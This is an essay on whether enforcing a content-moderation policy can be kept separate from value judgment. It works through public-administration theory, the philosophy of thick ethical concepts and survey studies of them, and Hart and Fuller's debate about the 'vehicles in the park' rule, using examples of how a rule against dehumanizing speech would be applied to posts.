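# Whether content policy enforcement can be separated from value judgment

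## The claim that a system can enforce rules while people hold the values

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online service and acting on those that may not. Most large services work from a content policy, a set of written rules about what users may post, such as Meta's Community Standards for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads. In *Content Moderation Futures*, a study based on workshops with 33 people who work in the field, Blackwell (2025) describes the usual penalties for breaking such rules as removing the post or suspending the account, temporarily or permanently.

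Volume explains much of how companies organize this work. In *Hard Questions*, a 2017 statement, Richard Allan, then a Facebook policy executive, reported that the company was deleting around 66,000 posts a week that users had flagged as hate speech. Blackwell describes the typical commercial moderator as working for an outside contractor in a lower-wage region and reviewing hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each. Moderators working at that pace cannot reconsider what the service ought to tolerate every time they review a post. Companies therefore have a small group decide what the service will tolerate and write it down, while a much larger system of reviewers and software enforces the policy by checking posts against it and acting on the results.

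The separation claim is that people alone can make the value judgments when they write a policy, leaving a system to make only factual judgments when it enforces that policy. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim when it describes a language model that lets developers enforce diverse standards "without relying on predefined value judgments". If the claim is true, arguments about what people may say belong with the rule-writers, and enforcement should be judged only on its accuracy. If it is false, enforcement involves some choices about what people may say that the rule-writers did not make and may never see.

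### From a written rule to an action on a post

Suppose a service adopts the rule "Remove posts that dehumanize people because of their religion; allow posts that report or condemn such speech." A user writes about pilgrims, "They swarm over our town like locusts."

Real services have used similar rules. Allan recounts that when the number of migrants arriving in Germany rose, Facebook wrote guidelines against dehumanizing references to migrants, "such as comparisons to animals, to filth or to trash", but let users argue about immigration itself. It also allowed people to repeat hateful language to condemn it.

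Once the rule exists, the company needs examples of what it covers. Annotators read sample posts and give each a label, such as "violation" or "allowed", so that the posts can be used to train or test a classifier. A label that engineers treat as correct for training or scoring is called the reference label. Blackwell notes that much of this work is done by on-demand workers, who turn cultural context into a form that computers can process.

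A classifier is a program that assigns a post to a category, often with a probability. Engineers can train one on the labeled posts, but they must relabel and retrain when the rule changes. Or they can use a policy-steerable model, which takes the written policy as input at the time of use and labels content against it. Either way, the output for the locust post might be a 0.7 probability of a violation, and someone has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the system acts. The post would come down at a threshold of 0.6 but stay up at 0.9. Larger services often use several bands, acting automatically on the most confident results and sending less certain ones to human review. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that even systems with openly published harm categories often use proprietary severity scores to set their thresholds.

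The system can then make two kinds of error. A wrong removal takes down a post that the policy allows, and a missed violation leaves up a post that it forbids. In 2016, Facebook wrongly removed a post in which the activist Shaun King displayed hate mail he had received. The company did not recognize at first that King had shared the slurs to condemn them, and it restored the post and apologized after hearing of the mistake. If a newspaper quoted the locust sentence in a report on harassment of pilgrims, removing the report would be the same error. Calling either outcome an error assumes that the policy has a right answer for the post, which is part of what the separation claim has to establish.

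The last step is the appeal, in which a user contests the decision and a person or a second system reviews it. Michael Ong, a practitioner in the field, observes in his essay *Mapping the Ethical Dimensions of Trust & Safety Work* that the people who made the first decision rarely handle the appeal, and so almost never learn whether they were right.

### Facts, value judgments and discretion

For this claim, a fact is something true whether or not anyone approves of it. It is a fact that the post contains the word "locusts", that it is about pilgrims, and that the user wrote the sentence rather than quoting it. A value judgment holds that something is good, bad, better, worse, acceptable or unacceptable. Examples are that nobody should talk about pilgrims this way, or that a town's residents may vent about crowds in whatever terms they like.

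Many hard moderation cases depend only on facts. The word "kalar" in Myanmar has innocuous uses but is also a slur against Muslims. Facebook's policy was to remove it when a user aimed it at a person or group and to leave it otherwise. Allan admits that the company had trouble enforcing this, which he attributes mainly to the difficulty of understanding context. His other example is the slogan "burn flags not fags", which could be an attack on gay people, an attempt to reclaim a slur, a call to protest or, from a British speaker, advice against smoking. Knowing who wrote it and for whom would help a lot in deciding which was meant. A defender of the separation claim can fairly say that errors like these come from missing information rather than hidden values.

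Discretion is the choice a written rule leaves to the person applying it, which is different from value judgment. A reviewer who may take two equally urgent cases in either order has discretion but needs no values to use it. A rule-writer's judgment that insults to believers are intolerable, meanwhile, can reach the reviewer as an instruction that leaves no discretion. The two are still connected, because when a rule leaves a choice open, the reviewer has to decide on some other basis, and one obvious basis is their own sense of what is acceptable.

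Practitioners disagree sharply about how much room enforcement leaves for judgment. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, policies for frontline teams are meant to be "black and white codes" that require as little personal judgment as possible. They say that frontline reviewers are mostly not allowed to use discretion and that machine-learning models are incapable of it. Cases that need more thought go to specialists, who can handle only a tiny fraction of the total. Ong, by contrast, argues that every moderation decision, policy limit or detection rule "encodes a hidden value judgment".

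Ong asserts this more than he argues for it, and his three examples do not all bear on the separation claim. Drafting the criteria for suspending an account is rule-writing, and everyone agrees that rule-writers make value judgments. His comparison of fraud adjudicators to prosecutors is more relevant because it concerns people who apply rules that someone else wrote. His remark that whoever calibrates a hate speech classifier implicitly decides what a community can bear is relevant too. On the other side, a ban on discretion tells reviewers what to do but does not make the policy complete, so a reviewer facing the locust post without permission to use judgment still has to press one button or the other.

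### The argument and its premises

Stated as an argument, the separation claim has four premises:

1. The enforcer can apply the policy's terms without evaluating anything.
2. The text of the policy settles the cases that arise.
3. The enforcer's own values do not affect what it finds.
4. Acting on the finding needs no further value choice.

The enforcer is whatever checks the post, whether a reviewer, a classifier or both. If all four conditions hold, the post can be read and removed without anyone having to judge what is acceptable.

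A rule against posts longer than 500 characters easily satisfies the premises, but the rule about dehumanizing speech puts each of them in doubt for a different reason. Perhaps nobody can call a sentence dehumanizing without already condemning it, or perhaps the word reduces to a plain description such as "compares people to animals, insects or objects". Even with that description, the rule may not settle the case. The writer could be annoyed about traffic, and the rule contains no guidance on whether an insult to pilgrims is then "because of their religion". Even if the policy team added a clause to cover this, two annotators, one a regular pilgrim and the other a resident who cannot get to work during the festival, might still interpret the same seven words differently. And if everyone agreed on how to read the sentence, a classifier's output of 0.7 would not settle whether that score is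 high enough to act on.

These are separate ways to fail, so fixing one does not fix the others. A better-drafted policy does not settle the choice of threshold, and even a perfectly impartial annotator cannot supply a clause that the policy lacks. The failures also require different kinds of evidence. Philosophy of language and legal theory bear on whether terms are free of evaluation and whether texts settle cases, while experiments can measure whether an annotator's values shift the labels.

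### Three strengths of the conclusion

How much a failed premise matters depends on which conclusion its defender wants to reach. The strict conclusion, that enforcement contains no value judgment at all, requires every premise to be true, and a single evaluative word in the policy is enough to refute it.

A more moderate conclusion is that enforcement adds no value judgments to those the rule-writers made. Suppose the policy team decides that likening believers to insects degrades them, and lists insect comparisons in its guidance. A reviewer who then removes the locust post is applying the team's judgment. This conclusion allows evaluative language in the rule if the writers have already made the evaluations it requires, but it does not hold if the enforcer has to fill gaps. The statement in *CoPE* fits this version best, since the developers who write the policy supply the values and the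 model is supposed to add none of its own.

The weakest conclusion is that people keep authority over whatever value judgments enforcement contains. Someone could hold this while conceding that all four premises are false. It depends on institutions that let people see the judgments, overrule them and change the system that produces them. Secret thresholds and appeals whose results never reach the original decision-makers count against it, even in a service whose classifier follows the policy closely. Someone who defends only this conclusion still makes a worthwhile claim, but has given up the idea that enforcement is purely technical.

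### Politics and administration

American scholars of government argued over a very similar claim long before online services existed. In 1887, during a campaign to reform a corrupt civil service, the future president Woodrow Wilson argued in *The Study of Administration* that "administration lies outside the proper sphere of politics". In his scheme, politics set the tasks and administration carried them out. "Every particular application of general law is an act of administration", he wrote. His examples included assessing taxes, hanging a criminal and delivering the mail, and checking a post against a policy would also fit his definition.

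Wilson, though, wrote that an official has, and should have, "a will of his own in the choice of means". He considered large powers and "unhampered discretion" indispensable to responsibility, because the public can praise or blame an official only for what the official was free to decide. Modern frontline moderation keeps his division of labor, but its exacting codes and ban on discretion remove the responsibility that was his reason for trusting that division.

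In *Politics and Administration*, Frank Goodnow (1900) described politics as expressing the state's will and administration as executing it. He soon conceded that the two functions do not belong to two separate groups of people. The body that executes the will usually also expresses it "in its details", within general principles set from above. Some systems gave officers wide discretion over those details, while others gave them almost none. In the latter, a legislature that disliked the results could only regulate the officers' duties more minutely and rely on the courts. Content policy teams have ended up in much the same position. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe standards that become more exacting as their writers try to cover a growing number of edge cases.

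By the 1930s, the concession about details had become an objection. *The politics-administration dichotomy* (Overeem, 2010) traces this objection to the administrative scholar Luther Gulick, who wrote in 1933 that any government employee with discretion "is by circumstances compelled to determine policy". Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, accepted that officials at every level make decisions and looked for a better way to distinguish politics from administration.

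Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) drew the line between facts and values inside each decision. A decision is a value judgment so far as it leads toward the choice of final goals, and a factual judgment so far as it concerns how to reach them. A town that builds a street has to consider the smoothness, permanence and cost of each kind of pavement, which are matters of fact. It also has to weigh traffic safety against property values and the burden on taxpayers. The final choice depends on the weights given to the objectives and on estimates of how far each plan would achieve them. On this view, a superior can set the weights and leave the estimates to experts, which is nearly the modern claim that enforcement can be separated from value judgment.

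Simon acknowledged that problems "do not come to the administrator carefully wrapped in bundles" with the values already sorted from the facts, and he called the sorting in the street case partial. He also described a recreation official who never weighs children's health against preventing delinquency, but whose program gives the two aims definite weights anyway by emphasizing athletics for adolescent boys. The official "cannot avoid the implications of his actual decisions". Similarly, a company that picks a threshold without discussing how bad wrong removals are compared with missed violations still gives weights to the two errors.

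Dwight Waldo, Simon's chief opponent, thought the whole approach was mistaken. *Demons, Spirits, and Elephants* (Dubnick, 2018), a history of the quarrel, reports Waldo's objections that the distinction between fact and value is more logical than real, that a tool of analysis would turn into a program of action, and that the distinction separates means from ends when administration has to join them. In 1952 Waldo added that efficiency, the supposedly neutral standard of the new science, is not neutral. Simon replied the same year in a published exchange, *Development of Theory of Democratic Administration* (Simon, Drucker and Waldo, 1952). He complained that Waldo had not defined his key terms or stated his premises, so Simon could not reconstruct his reasoning.

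Simon had a point about rigor, but the passages Dubnick quotes from his reply don't answer the charge about efficiency. Waldo's first objection is weaker than it looks, since Simon had already granted that facts and values arrive mixed together. Waldo's warning about programs of action is harder to answer. One can distinguish two elements in a decision without being able to assign them to different people, and an organization or a moderation system needs to assign them. Simon later played down the dispute, saying when he accepted an award named after Waldo in 1995 that there had been "no real conflict" between them, only different priorities.

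Most scholars of public administration came to treat the dichotomy between politics and administration as discredited. Overeem (2021) defends a version of it in *Public administration and politics*. He argues that officials' discretion cannot refute the dichotomy, because higher authorities set the limits of that discretion, which therefore presupposes a hierarchy between politics and administration. In his 2010 doctoral thesis, he also contends that studies of how officials behave cannot falsify the dichotomy, because it is a norm about how government should work.

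Neither defense supports the stricter forms of the separation claim. An official who chooses within limits may still rely on values that no superior has settled, so the argument from limits supports little more than continued human authority. The appeal to norms does not apply here because the separation claim is about what a system can do. If annotators or classifiers cannot find violations without bringing in their own values, that is evidence against the claim.

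## Words that describe and evaluate at once

The first premise of the separation claim is that an enforcer can apply a policy's terms without evaluating anything. This is plainly true of some terms, since checking whether a post contains a link requires no view about good and bad. It is much less clear that anyone can decide whether a post is cruel, or whether it dehumanizes pilgrims, without such a view. Philosophers have argued about words like these since the 1950s.

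Philosophers call "good", "wrong" and "permissible" thin terms because they evaluate something while describing very little of it. If Jane reports that Max did something bad, her listener learns that she disapproves but almost nothing about what he did. "Cruel", "selfish" and "generous" are thick terms, which describe and evaluate together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams coined "thick concept" in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, with treachery, brutality and courage among his examples. He held that such concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether an act is selfish depends on the facts, since even a very bad act isn't selfish unless the agent put some interest of their own ahead of other people's. Once people agree that an act is selfish, they usually have a reason to respond to it, such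 as by refusing to go along.

That combination suits rule-writers, who want a word that a reviewer can check against a post and that explains to the user why the post had to be removed. It also makes the first premise doubtful.

### Sorting the words of a policy

Some policy words evaluate much more than others. The table orders them from words that only describe to one that does little except evaluate.

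| Policy word | What a reviewer looks for | What the word adds by way of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| link | An address that opens another page | Nothing |
| nudity | Uncovered parts of the body, which the policy can name | Nothing, though many readers have feelings about it |
| harassment | Repeated or targeted contact that the recipient does not want | The contact is unjustified |
| dehumanizing | Speech that presents people as less than human | The speech degrades them |
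| gratuitous | Gore, violence or nudity beyond what some purpose requires | No worthwhile purpose justifies it |
| inappropriate | Almost nothing in particular | The post is unacceptable |

"Nudity" is near the top even though people argue about it so much. Their arguments are about whether to allow it and which body parts should count, and the rule-writers can settle both questions in advance. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen use large collections of text to separate thick and thin adjectives from purely descriptive ones, such as "narrow", and from value-associated ones, such as "sunny". Most people like sunny weather, but a forecaster who predicts it is not praising anything, and "nudity" seems to be the same kind of word.

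A reporter who calls a minister's office nine times in a day is making repeated, targeted and unwanted contact, but few people would call this "harassment". To distinguish it from nine calls by a former boyfriend, a reviewer seems to need some idea of what justifies bothering a person. Applying the word "gratuitous" takes even more judgment. To decide whether a photograph of a bombed street is gratuitously violent, a reviewer must first work out what the photograph is for, and then whether that purpose justifies showing a body.

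The premise therefore holds for "link" and "nudity" and fails for "inappropriate" unless the policy defines the word. The dispute is over the thick terms that fall between these two kinds of words.

### McDowell's outsider

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued against non-cognitivists, who hold that evaluative words express attitudes rather than state facts. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* describes them as believing that a thick concept splits into a description and an evaluation, and that people can master the concept independently of the evaluation.

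The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out McDowell's reply in two premises. First, if a thick term splits into an evaluation and a neutral description that covers exactly the same things, a person could learn to apply the term correctly from the description alone, without understanding the evaluation. Second, nobody could learn to apply it correctly that way. McDowell concludes that thick terms do not split like this. "Correctly" is a demanding standard here, because it includes applying the word to new cases and noticing one's own mistakes.

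The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which McDowell supports with the case of an outsider who doesn't share a community's values and cannot even imagine why anybody would object to an overt sexual display. The outsider can list everything the locals have called "lewd". But when a new dance arrives in town, he has to decide what it has in common with the items on his list, and it is hard to see how he could do this without some sense of what bothers the locals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives a similar case from the philosopher Margaret Little. People can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing somebody sensitive or leaving a person off a party list, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not cruel. Little doubts that anyone could say what unites the first three and excludes the doctor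 without relying on the idea of cruelty.

Cruelty might match some neutral property that ordinary speakers know nothing about, just as water is H2O even though nobody could have discovered this by thinking about what "water" means. An outsider who found that property, or a machine that picked it up by imitating labeled examples, could then use the word perfectly. To rule this out, McDowell needs the stronger claim that the things a thick term covers share no neutral pattern, known or unknown, which philosophers call shapelessness. Attempts to define thick words neutrally have a poor record, and intuitively the outsider would fail. Both are some evidence for shapelessness, but neither comes close to proving it.

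Even if the claim is true, it might not show that evaluation unites the cases, because a word can be impossible to define in other terms for reasons unrelated to values. It may also be impossible to say what all pains have in common, across every creature that can feel them, without using the concept of pain, yet "pain" is on most accounts a descriptive word.

If McDowell is right, a reviewer who meets a new insult has to understand why people object to insults of that sort. That is enough to refute the strict conclusion that enforcement contains no value judgment at all. The moderate conclusion, that enforcement adds no value judgments of its own, is safer. Williams accepted McDowell's argument but thought an anthropologist could follow a foreign community's use of "chaste" by "imaginatively" grasping the point of the word, without coming to admire chastity. A reviewer might likewise grasp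 the policy team's idea of what degrades people without coming to share it.

### Splitting the word in two

R. M. Hare had made much the same distinction as Williams more than thirty years earlier. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he separated primarily evaluative words, such as "good", from secondarily evaluative ones, which include many of the words now called thick. He thought a thick word's evaluation could be separated from its description. A speaker who does not share the contempt in "kraut" can say "German" and refer to exactly the same people. Hare admitted that English seldom has a neutral equivalent for words like "rude", but he saw no reason why it could not have one. Until it did, a speaker could use "rude" without the evaluation by putting it in scare quotes or saying it in a certain tone of voice.

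The first premise depends on something like Hare's theory being true of policy words. If a neutral term can pick out the same content as "dehumanizing," the policy team can find that term, judge the content wrong, and have reviewers apply only the neutral description.

Philippa Foot went further, arguing in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offense by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. Since calling a remark rude condemns it, a condemnation would follow from a plain description. Hare objected that by the same reasoning, the existence of a contemptuous word for Germans would force anyone who accepts that a man comes from Germany to despise him. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Hare showed only that people may refuse to use a word. The word can still be true, as "prune" is true of a dried plum even for someone who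 hates the word.

Foot wanted to close the gap between facts and values, but her conclusion would help anyone who wants to keep values out of enforcement. A reviewer could establish the facts about offense and respect, and the verdict would follow. However, her description is not obviously neutral. People who disagree about whether a guest was rude to leave before the speeches will probably also disagree about whether his leaving indicated a lack of respect.

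Simon Blackburn also favors separating the two parts, partly because he thought criticism could depend on it. Some people call adult women "cute", and he thought they were responding with admiration or envy to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To criticize them, he argued, one has to be able to distinguish the appearance from the admiration. Policy teams often face the same problem when they inherit a word such as "indecent". They need to be able to describe what the word covers before they can ask whether a service should go on condemning it. Blackburn still thought that the evaluation affects where people apply a word. In his phrase, "evaluation drives extension", where a word's extension is the set of things it applies to.

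*From Thick to Thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) offers two patterns of analysis on which both ideas could be true. In the simpler one, calling a distribution of goods "just" means saying that it is good and that it has certain features, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The word's meaning does not list those features. It specifies only that they concern how goods are spread among people, so people using the word still have to work out which ways of spreading goods are good.

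"Dehumanizing" fits this pattern quite well. To call a post dehumanizing is to say that it presents people as something other than human, and that this presentation is bad because of features that would make any presentation that had them bad. Someone who knows only the descriptive half of the meaning can find all the posts that present people as something other than human. To pick out the violations, they also need to know which of these presentations are bad.

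A word can have separable parts without having a neutral equivalent. "Winning ticket" divides into "ticket" and "winning", but a person who knows only what a ticket is cannot pick out the winning ones. Similarly, if an evaluation helps determine which cases a word covers, removing it leaves a description of a larger group. Elstein and Hurka can therefore agree with McDowell that the outsider would fail to identify the right cases, and still hold that the meaning of a thick term consists of a description and a thin evaluation.

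Their second pattern puts another evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is roughly one in which somebody accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, and which is good for that reason. Running into a burning house to fetch a child meets the description and doing it to win a bet doesn't, but one has to know what a child's life is worth to tell them apart. "Gratuitous" appears to work this way. A policy team could drop all condemnation from the word and define it as "more graphic than a worthwhile purpose requires", but reviewers would still have to decide which purposes are worthwhile.

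The policy team can make some of these decisions beforehand, by ruling that news reporting is a worthwhile purpose and shock is not. But an example from Stephan Burton, who published a similar analysis in 1992, suggests why it might never finish. A person who takes a benefit for himself when he could have given the same benefit to each of two others may not be selfish, but the answer may change if there were seven others. It may change again if the benefit was sympathy rather than money. Each of these details is descriptive and could go into a rule, but people find out which ones matter by asking whether the act was bad, often only when the case is in front of them.

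### Evaluation as background

On all the theories so far except Hare's, an enforcer who applies a thick term has to make or borrow an evaluation. Pekka Väyrynen, who also wrote the Stanford entry, disagrees, arguing in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that the evaluation is not part of what a thick term means. Speakers convey it by using the word, because everyone knows that people who call something "cruel" mostly disapprove of it. The disapproval normally stays in the background and becomes the topic only when somebody challenges it.

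Väyrynen relies partly on how people avoid words they dislike. Someone who sees nothing admirable in sexual restraint will not want to say "Isolde is chaste", ask "Is Isolde chaste?" or say that she isn't. This reluctance makes sense if the word carries approval as a background assumption. It would be odd if approval were part of the sentence's content, since asking a question does not assert its content. He also points to sentences in which speakers seem to set the evaluation aside. A visitor can complain that this year's carnival wasn't lewd and hope that the next one will be, and many people find nothing wrong with the remark.

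Philosophers who think the evaluation is part of the word's meaning have answers to this. Brent Kyle suggests that someone who thinks sexual restraint is never good in itself must also think that nothing is chaste. On his account, such a person won't ask whether Isolde is chaste, because the question implies that she might be. This explains the reluctance about as well as Väyrynen's account does, although Kyle needs a separate explanation for "Isolde isn't chaste". The carnival example is harder for philosophers on Kyle's side, who may have to say that the speaker isn't using "lewd" literally.

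Väyrynen's theory gives the first premise its strongest support since Hare's. If he is right, a reviewer who labels a post "dehumanizing" is reporting that it belongs to a certain class, and the disapproval comes from what everybody assumes about people who use the word. But he accepts that thick words rarely have neutral definitions, and one of his explanations is that the words depend on context, as "painful" does. A remark must be more offensive to count as rude in a locker room than in a courtroom. Even if "rude" is purely descriptive, a reviewer who isn't told which standard applies still has to choose one.

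### Whether speakers can take the evaluation back

Philosophers on both sides had mostly relied on their own sense of which sentences sound wrong. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, instead surveyed 868 English speakers and analyzed the answers of the 779 who passed a check on what a contradiction is. They split the participants into seven groups. Two groups read sentences in which a speaker described a person or an action with a negative word such as "rude" and then added "but by that I am not saying something negative" about it. Two more read equivalent sentences with positive words such as "friendly". All the participants rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

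The reasoning behind the test is that a speaker contradicts herself if she takes back part of a word's literal meaning, as when she calls something a couch and denies saying that it is furniture. But she can freely take back something she only suggested. "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests that Zoe left a few, but the speaker can add that Zoe may have eaten them all. The other three groups read sentences like these for comparison.

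| What the speaker takes back | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the literal meaning | A couch is furniture | 7.33 |
| Negative evaluation of an action | "rude" | 7.29 |
| Negative evaluation of a person | "rude" | 7.21 |
| Positive evaluation of a person | "friendly" | 6.22 |
| Positive evaluation of an action | "friendly" | 5.98 |
| A suggestion the wording usually carries | "Some" cookies means not all | 3.04 |
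| A suggestion that depends on the situation | Good-value chocolate is worth buying | 2.70 |

For negative words, the evaluation was about as hard to take back as literal meaning. "Cruel" scored 8.05 when applied to an action, compared with 6.10 for one of the sentences testing literal meaning, which used the word "lake". Positive evaluations were easier to take back, with scores as low as 5.12 for "honest". When Willemsen and Reuter pooled positive and negative words, the averages were slightly but significantly lower than those for literal meaning and far higher than those for suggestions. They concluded that the results favor the view that evaluation is part of the words' meaning.

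No theory of thick words had predicted the gap between positive and negative ones, although Willemsen and Reuter expected it and had found it in an earlier study. One explanation is that people can easily imagine someone being too honest but can hardly imagine someone being cruel to just the right degree. Another is that listeners are unwilling to let a speaker insult someone and then disown the insult, which would raise the ratings for negative words for reasons unrelated to meaning. Willemsen and Reuter had earlier preferred an explanation of the second kind in *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020), after three follow-up studies.

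In *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 700 people with a stronger disclaimer, in which the speaker adds that she means the word "in a fully neutral way". The evaluation in negative thick words was still hard to cancel. Positive ones averaged 4.90, but most answers were at the two ends of the scale, as if some participants heard "honest" as praise and others heard it as "no worse than one expects". A study of English, Dutch and Italian, *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), however, found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms. This disagreement matters little for content policy, because the thick terms in policies are nearly all negative.

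A more serious limitation here is that Willemsen and Reuter left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, because people do not widely share the evaluations in them. Services have some of their worst arguments in these areas. Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongful discrimination*, came closer to the language of a real policy by testing "discriminatory". In their last experiment, with 1,256 participants, calling something discriminatory while denying that it was morally wrong scored 6.00, against 2.46 for "selective", which has a similar descriptive meaning. When the speaker instead denied saying anything negative, the scores were 6.16 for "discriminatory" and 2.56 for "selective".

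Another result from the same experiment supports the separation claim more. For "offensive", "disrespectful" and "unfair", people gave 6.94 to a speaker who denied saying anything negative, but only 3.81 to one who denied that the thing was morally wrong. So a reviewer can apparently call a post offensive without believing that the person who posted it did wrong. This is still a value judgment, because it calls the post bad in some way, but it is much weaker than moral condemnation.

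The researchers also found that the meaning of "discrimination" has changed. In the early nineteenth century, Americans wrote of "nice discrimination" as a kind of good judgment. From the 1860s they often wrote "unjust discrimination", and by the 1930s they were dropping the adjective, apparently because the noun alone had come to imply injustice. A team that defines a policy word neutrally today can't be sure that reviewers will keep reading it that way.

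None of this refutes Väyrynen. Willemsen and Reuter tested whether a speaker can cancel the evaluation outright, and he agrees that doing so sounds bad. His evidence comes from roundabout sentences like the one about the carnival, which they did not test. They also say that their results leave room for theories on which speakers presuppose the evaluation.

More importantly for enforcement, these experiments examine what people convey when they use a word, while a reviewer must first decide whether the word applies. The two questions can have different answers. If Foot is right about "rude", facts alone determine whether the word applies, even though nobody can use it without condemning something. To test McDowell's second premise, researchers would have to give new cases to people who don't grasp the point of a thick word and see whether they sort those cases as everyone else does.

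### Replacing "dehumanize" with a list

A policy team can roughly test whether it needs a thick word such as "dehumanizing" by trying to write the rule without it. Facebook's guidance on migrants named comparisons to animals, filth and trash, so the team might replace its rule about dehumanizing speech with "Remove posts that compare members of a religion to animals, filth or trash." A reviewer can apply nearly all of this rule without an opinion about pilgrims, and would remove a post that says of them, "They swarm over our town like locusts."

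A rule against comparing people to animals or objects removes a post reporting that the pilgrims sang like nightingales all the way up the hill, and one in which a priest calls his congregation a flock. It also removes a passenger's complaint, made in sympathy with the pilgrims, that the railway packed them in like sardines. The rule misses "Someone should call pest control before the festival", which makes no explicit comparison, and "They are a cancer on this town", because its list does not include diseases. It also misses the claim that these people do not grieve for their children as others do, which mentions no animal or object and is arguably the most dehumanizing of these examples.

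The team can limit the list to vermin, which would allow comparisons to nightingales and sardines, but "vermin" means roughly "animals that people want to be rid of", and reviewers may disagree about pigeons. Naming the species avoids this disagreement, but a rule that names locusts would remove a baker's post that says, "They came through like locusts, not a loaf left by nine, best day of the year", even though he is delighted with the pilgrims. It is also not obvious which species to name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "pig" and "snake", as words for people, as an unsolved puzzle, since they seem to insult and to pass moral judgment at once. Calling a man a snake accuses him of treachery, and only a human being can be treacherous in that sense. Adding diseases and machines to the list catches the cancer post, but also one that praises the procession for running like clockwork.

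At every step, someone on the team sees that what the list has caught isn't what they meant. They are using their grasp of "dehumanize" to correct the list, as McDowell would expect. This is not conclusive evidence for his view, because a list of the causes of pain would need correcting in the same way. In this case, though, we can say fairly exactly that the list left out whether the speaker looks down on the people described. The resident who complained about a swarm looks down on the pilgrims in a way the baker does not.

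That suggests a better rule, against comparing members of a religion to animals or things in order to express contempt for them. The rule allows the nightingales, the sardines and the baker. Whether a writer feels contempt is a fact about the writer, which a reviewer can try to establish without feeling any contempt. But suppose a teenager posts that the pilgrims waddled past like ducks. He is comparing them to animals, and he is certainly being a little contemptuous. To decide whether he has dehumanized them, someone has to judge how much contempt is too much. The policy team can make that judgment itself by putting the ducks into its guidance, but it can't do so for a comparison it hasn't thought of.

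Or the team can keep the crude list on purpose. It would be quick to apply and the same for everyone, much like the "black and white codes" that Chakrabarti and colleagues describe, and it would make the first premise true. The reviewer who removes the nightingale post would be following the rule correctly, and the people who wrote the list would be responsible for accepting the loss of such posts for the sake of consistency. But the team would no longer be enforcing a rule against dehumanizing speech, and it would be inaccurate to keep telling users that it was.

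## Whether a written rule can settle its own application

The second premise of the separation claim is that the text of a policy settles the cases that arise. A rule against comparing members of a religion to animals, filth or trash does settle the case of the post saying that pilgrims sang like nightingales. The rule prohibits it, although nobody wanted that result. "Someone should call pest control before the festival" is harder because the comparison is only implied. Reviewers who look only for stated comparisons will leave that post up, while those who also count hints will remove it, and both can cite the rule's wording. Legal theorists have argued about this problem for more than sixty years, often using an imaginary rule about a park.

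### No vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart (1958), an Oxford legal philosopher, imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but Hart asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. He thought that a general word like "vehicle" must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, because otherwise people could not use rules to tell each other what to do. These make up the word's core. Around the core is what he called a "penumbra of debatable cases", which have some features of the standard instance and lack others. There, Hart wrote, "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". (His classifier was a person, usually a judge.)

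The judge can't deduce the answer, since the question is whether the rule covers the case. Comparing the case's features with those of the standard case does not always help either. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, describes how a judge who relied on the wrong features of a car could end up banning wheelchairs and letting helicopters land. Hart granted that one decision in the penumbra seems better than another because of some idea of what the law ought to be, though he thought it too easy to move from there to calling the judgment moral. A reviewer could decide the pest control post by asking what would keep advertisers happy. That is hardly a moral standard, but the reviewer is still judging one outcome better than another by a standard that the policy did not supply.

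Hart was answering the American legal realists, who stressed how often legal rules fail to determine results. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart believed many of them had focused too much on difficult appeals and so underestimated how much the law settles every day. The same could be true of critics of moderation, since newspapers rarely report on the easy posts. Still, platforms handle so many posts that even a small penumbra matters. If one in a hundred of the 66,000 posts that Facebook was deleting each week in 2017 had been debatable, reviewers would have made 660 decisions a week that the written rules did not settle.

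Some rules have no core. Schauer's examples include the "best interests" of a child in custody cases and a Montana law, later struck down, that required drivers only to be "reasonable" and "prudent". A policy against "inappropriate" posts is vague in the same way. Schauer distinguishes this vagueness from what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture, the possibility that even a precise term will become vague when something unexpected turns up. J. L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. A rule against posting photographs of people without their consent looked precise until software could produce a realistic picture of someone who had never been photographed. A policy team can clear up the vagueness it knows about before enforcement begins, but it can't do this for open texture.

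### Purpose in the easy cases

Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, thought Hart had conceded too little. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. Fuller concluded that easy cases are easy for a different reason than Hart supposed. A noisy car must be kept out whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect walkers, so nobody needs to ask which purpose it serves.

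His other example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law. Moderators face much the same choice when someone quotes an insult to condemn it and the policy has no exception for quotation.

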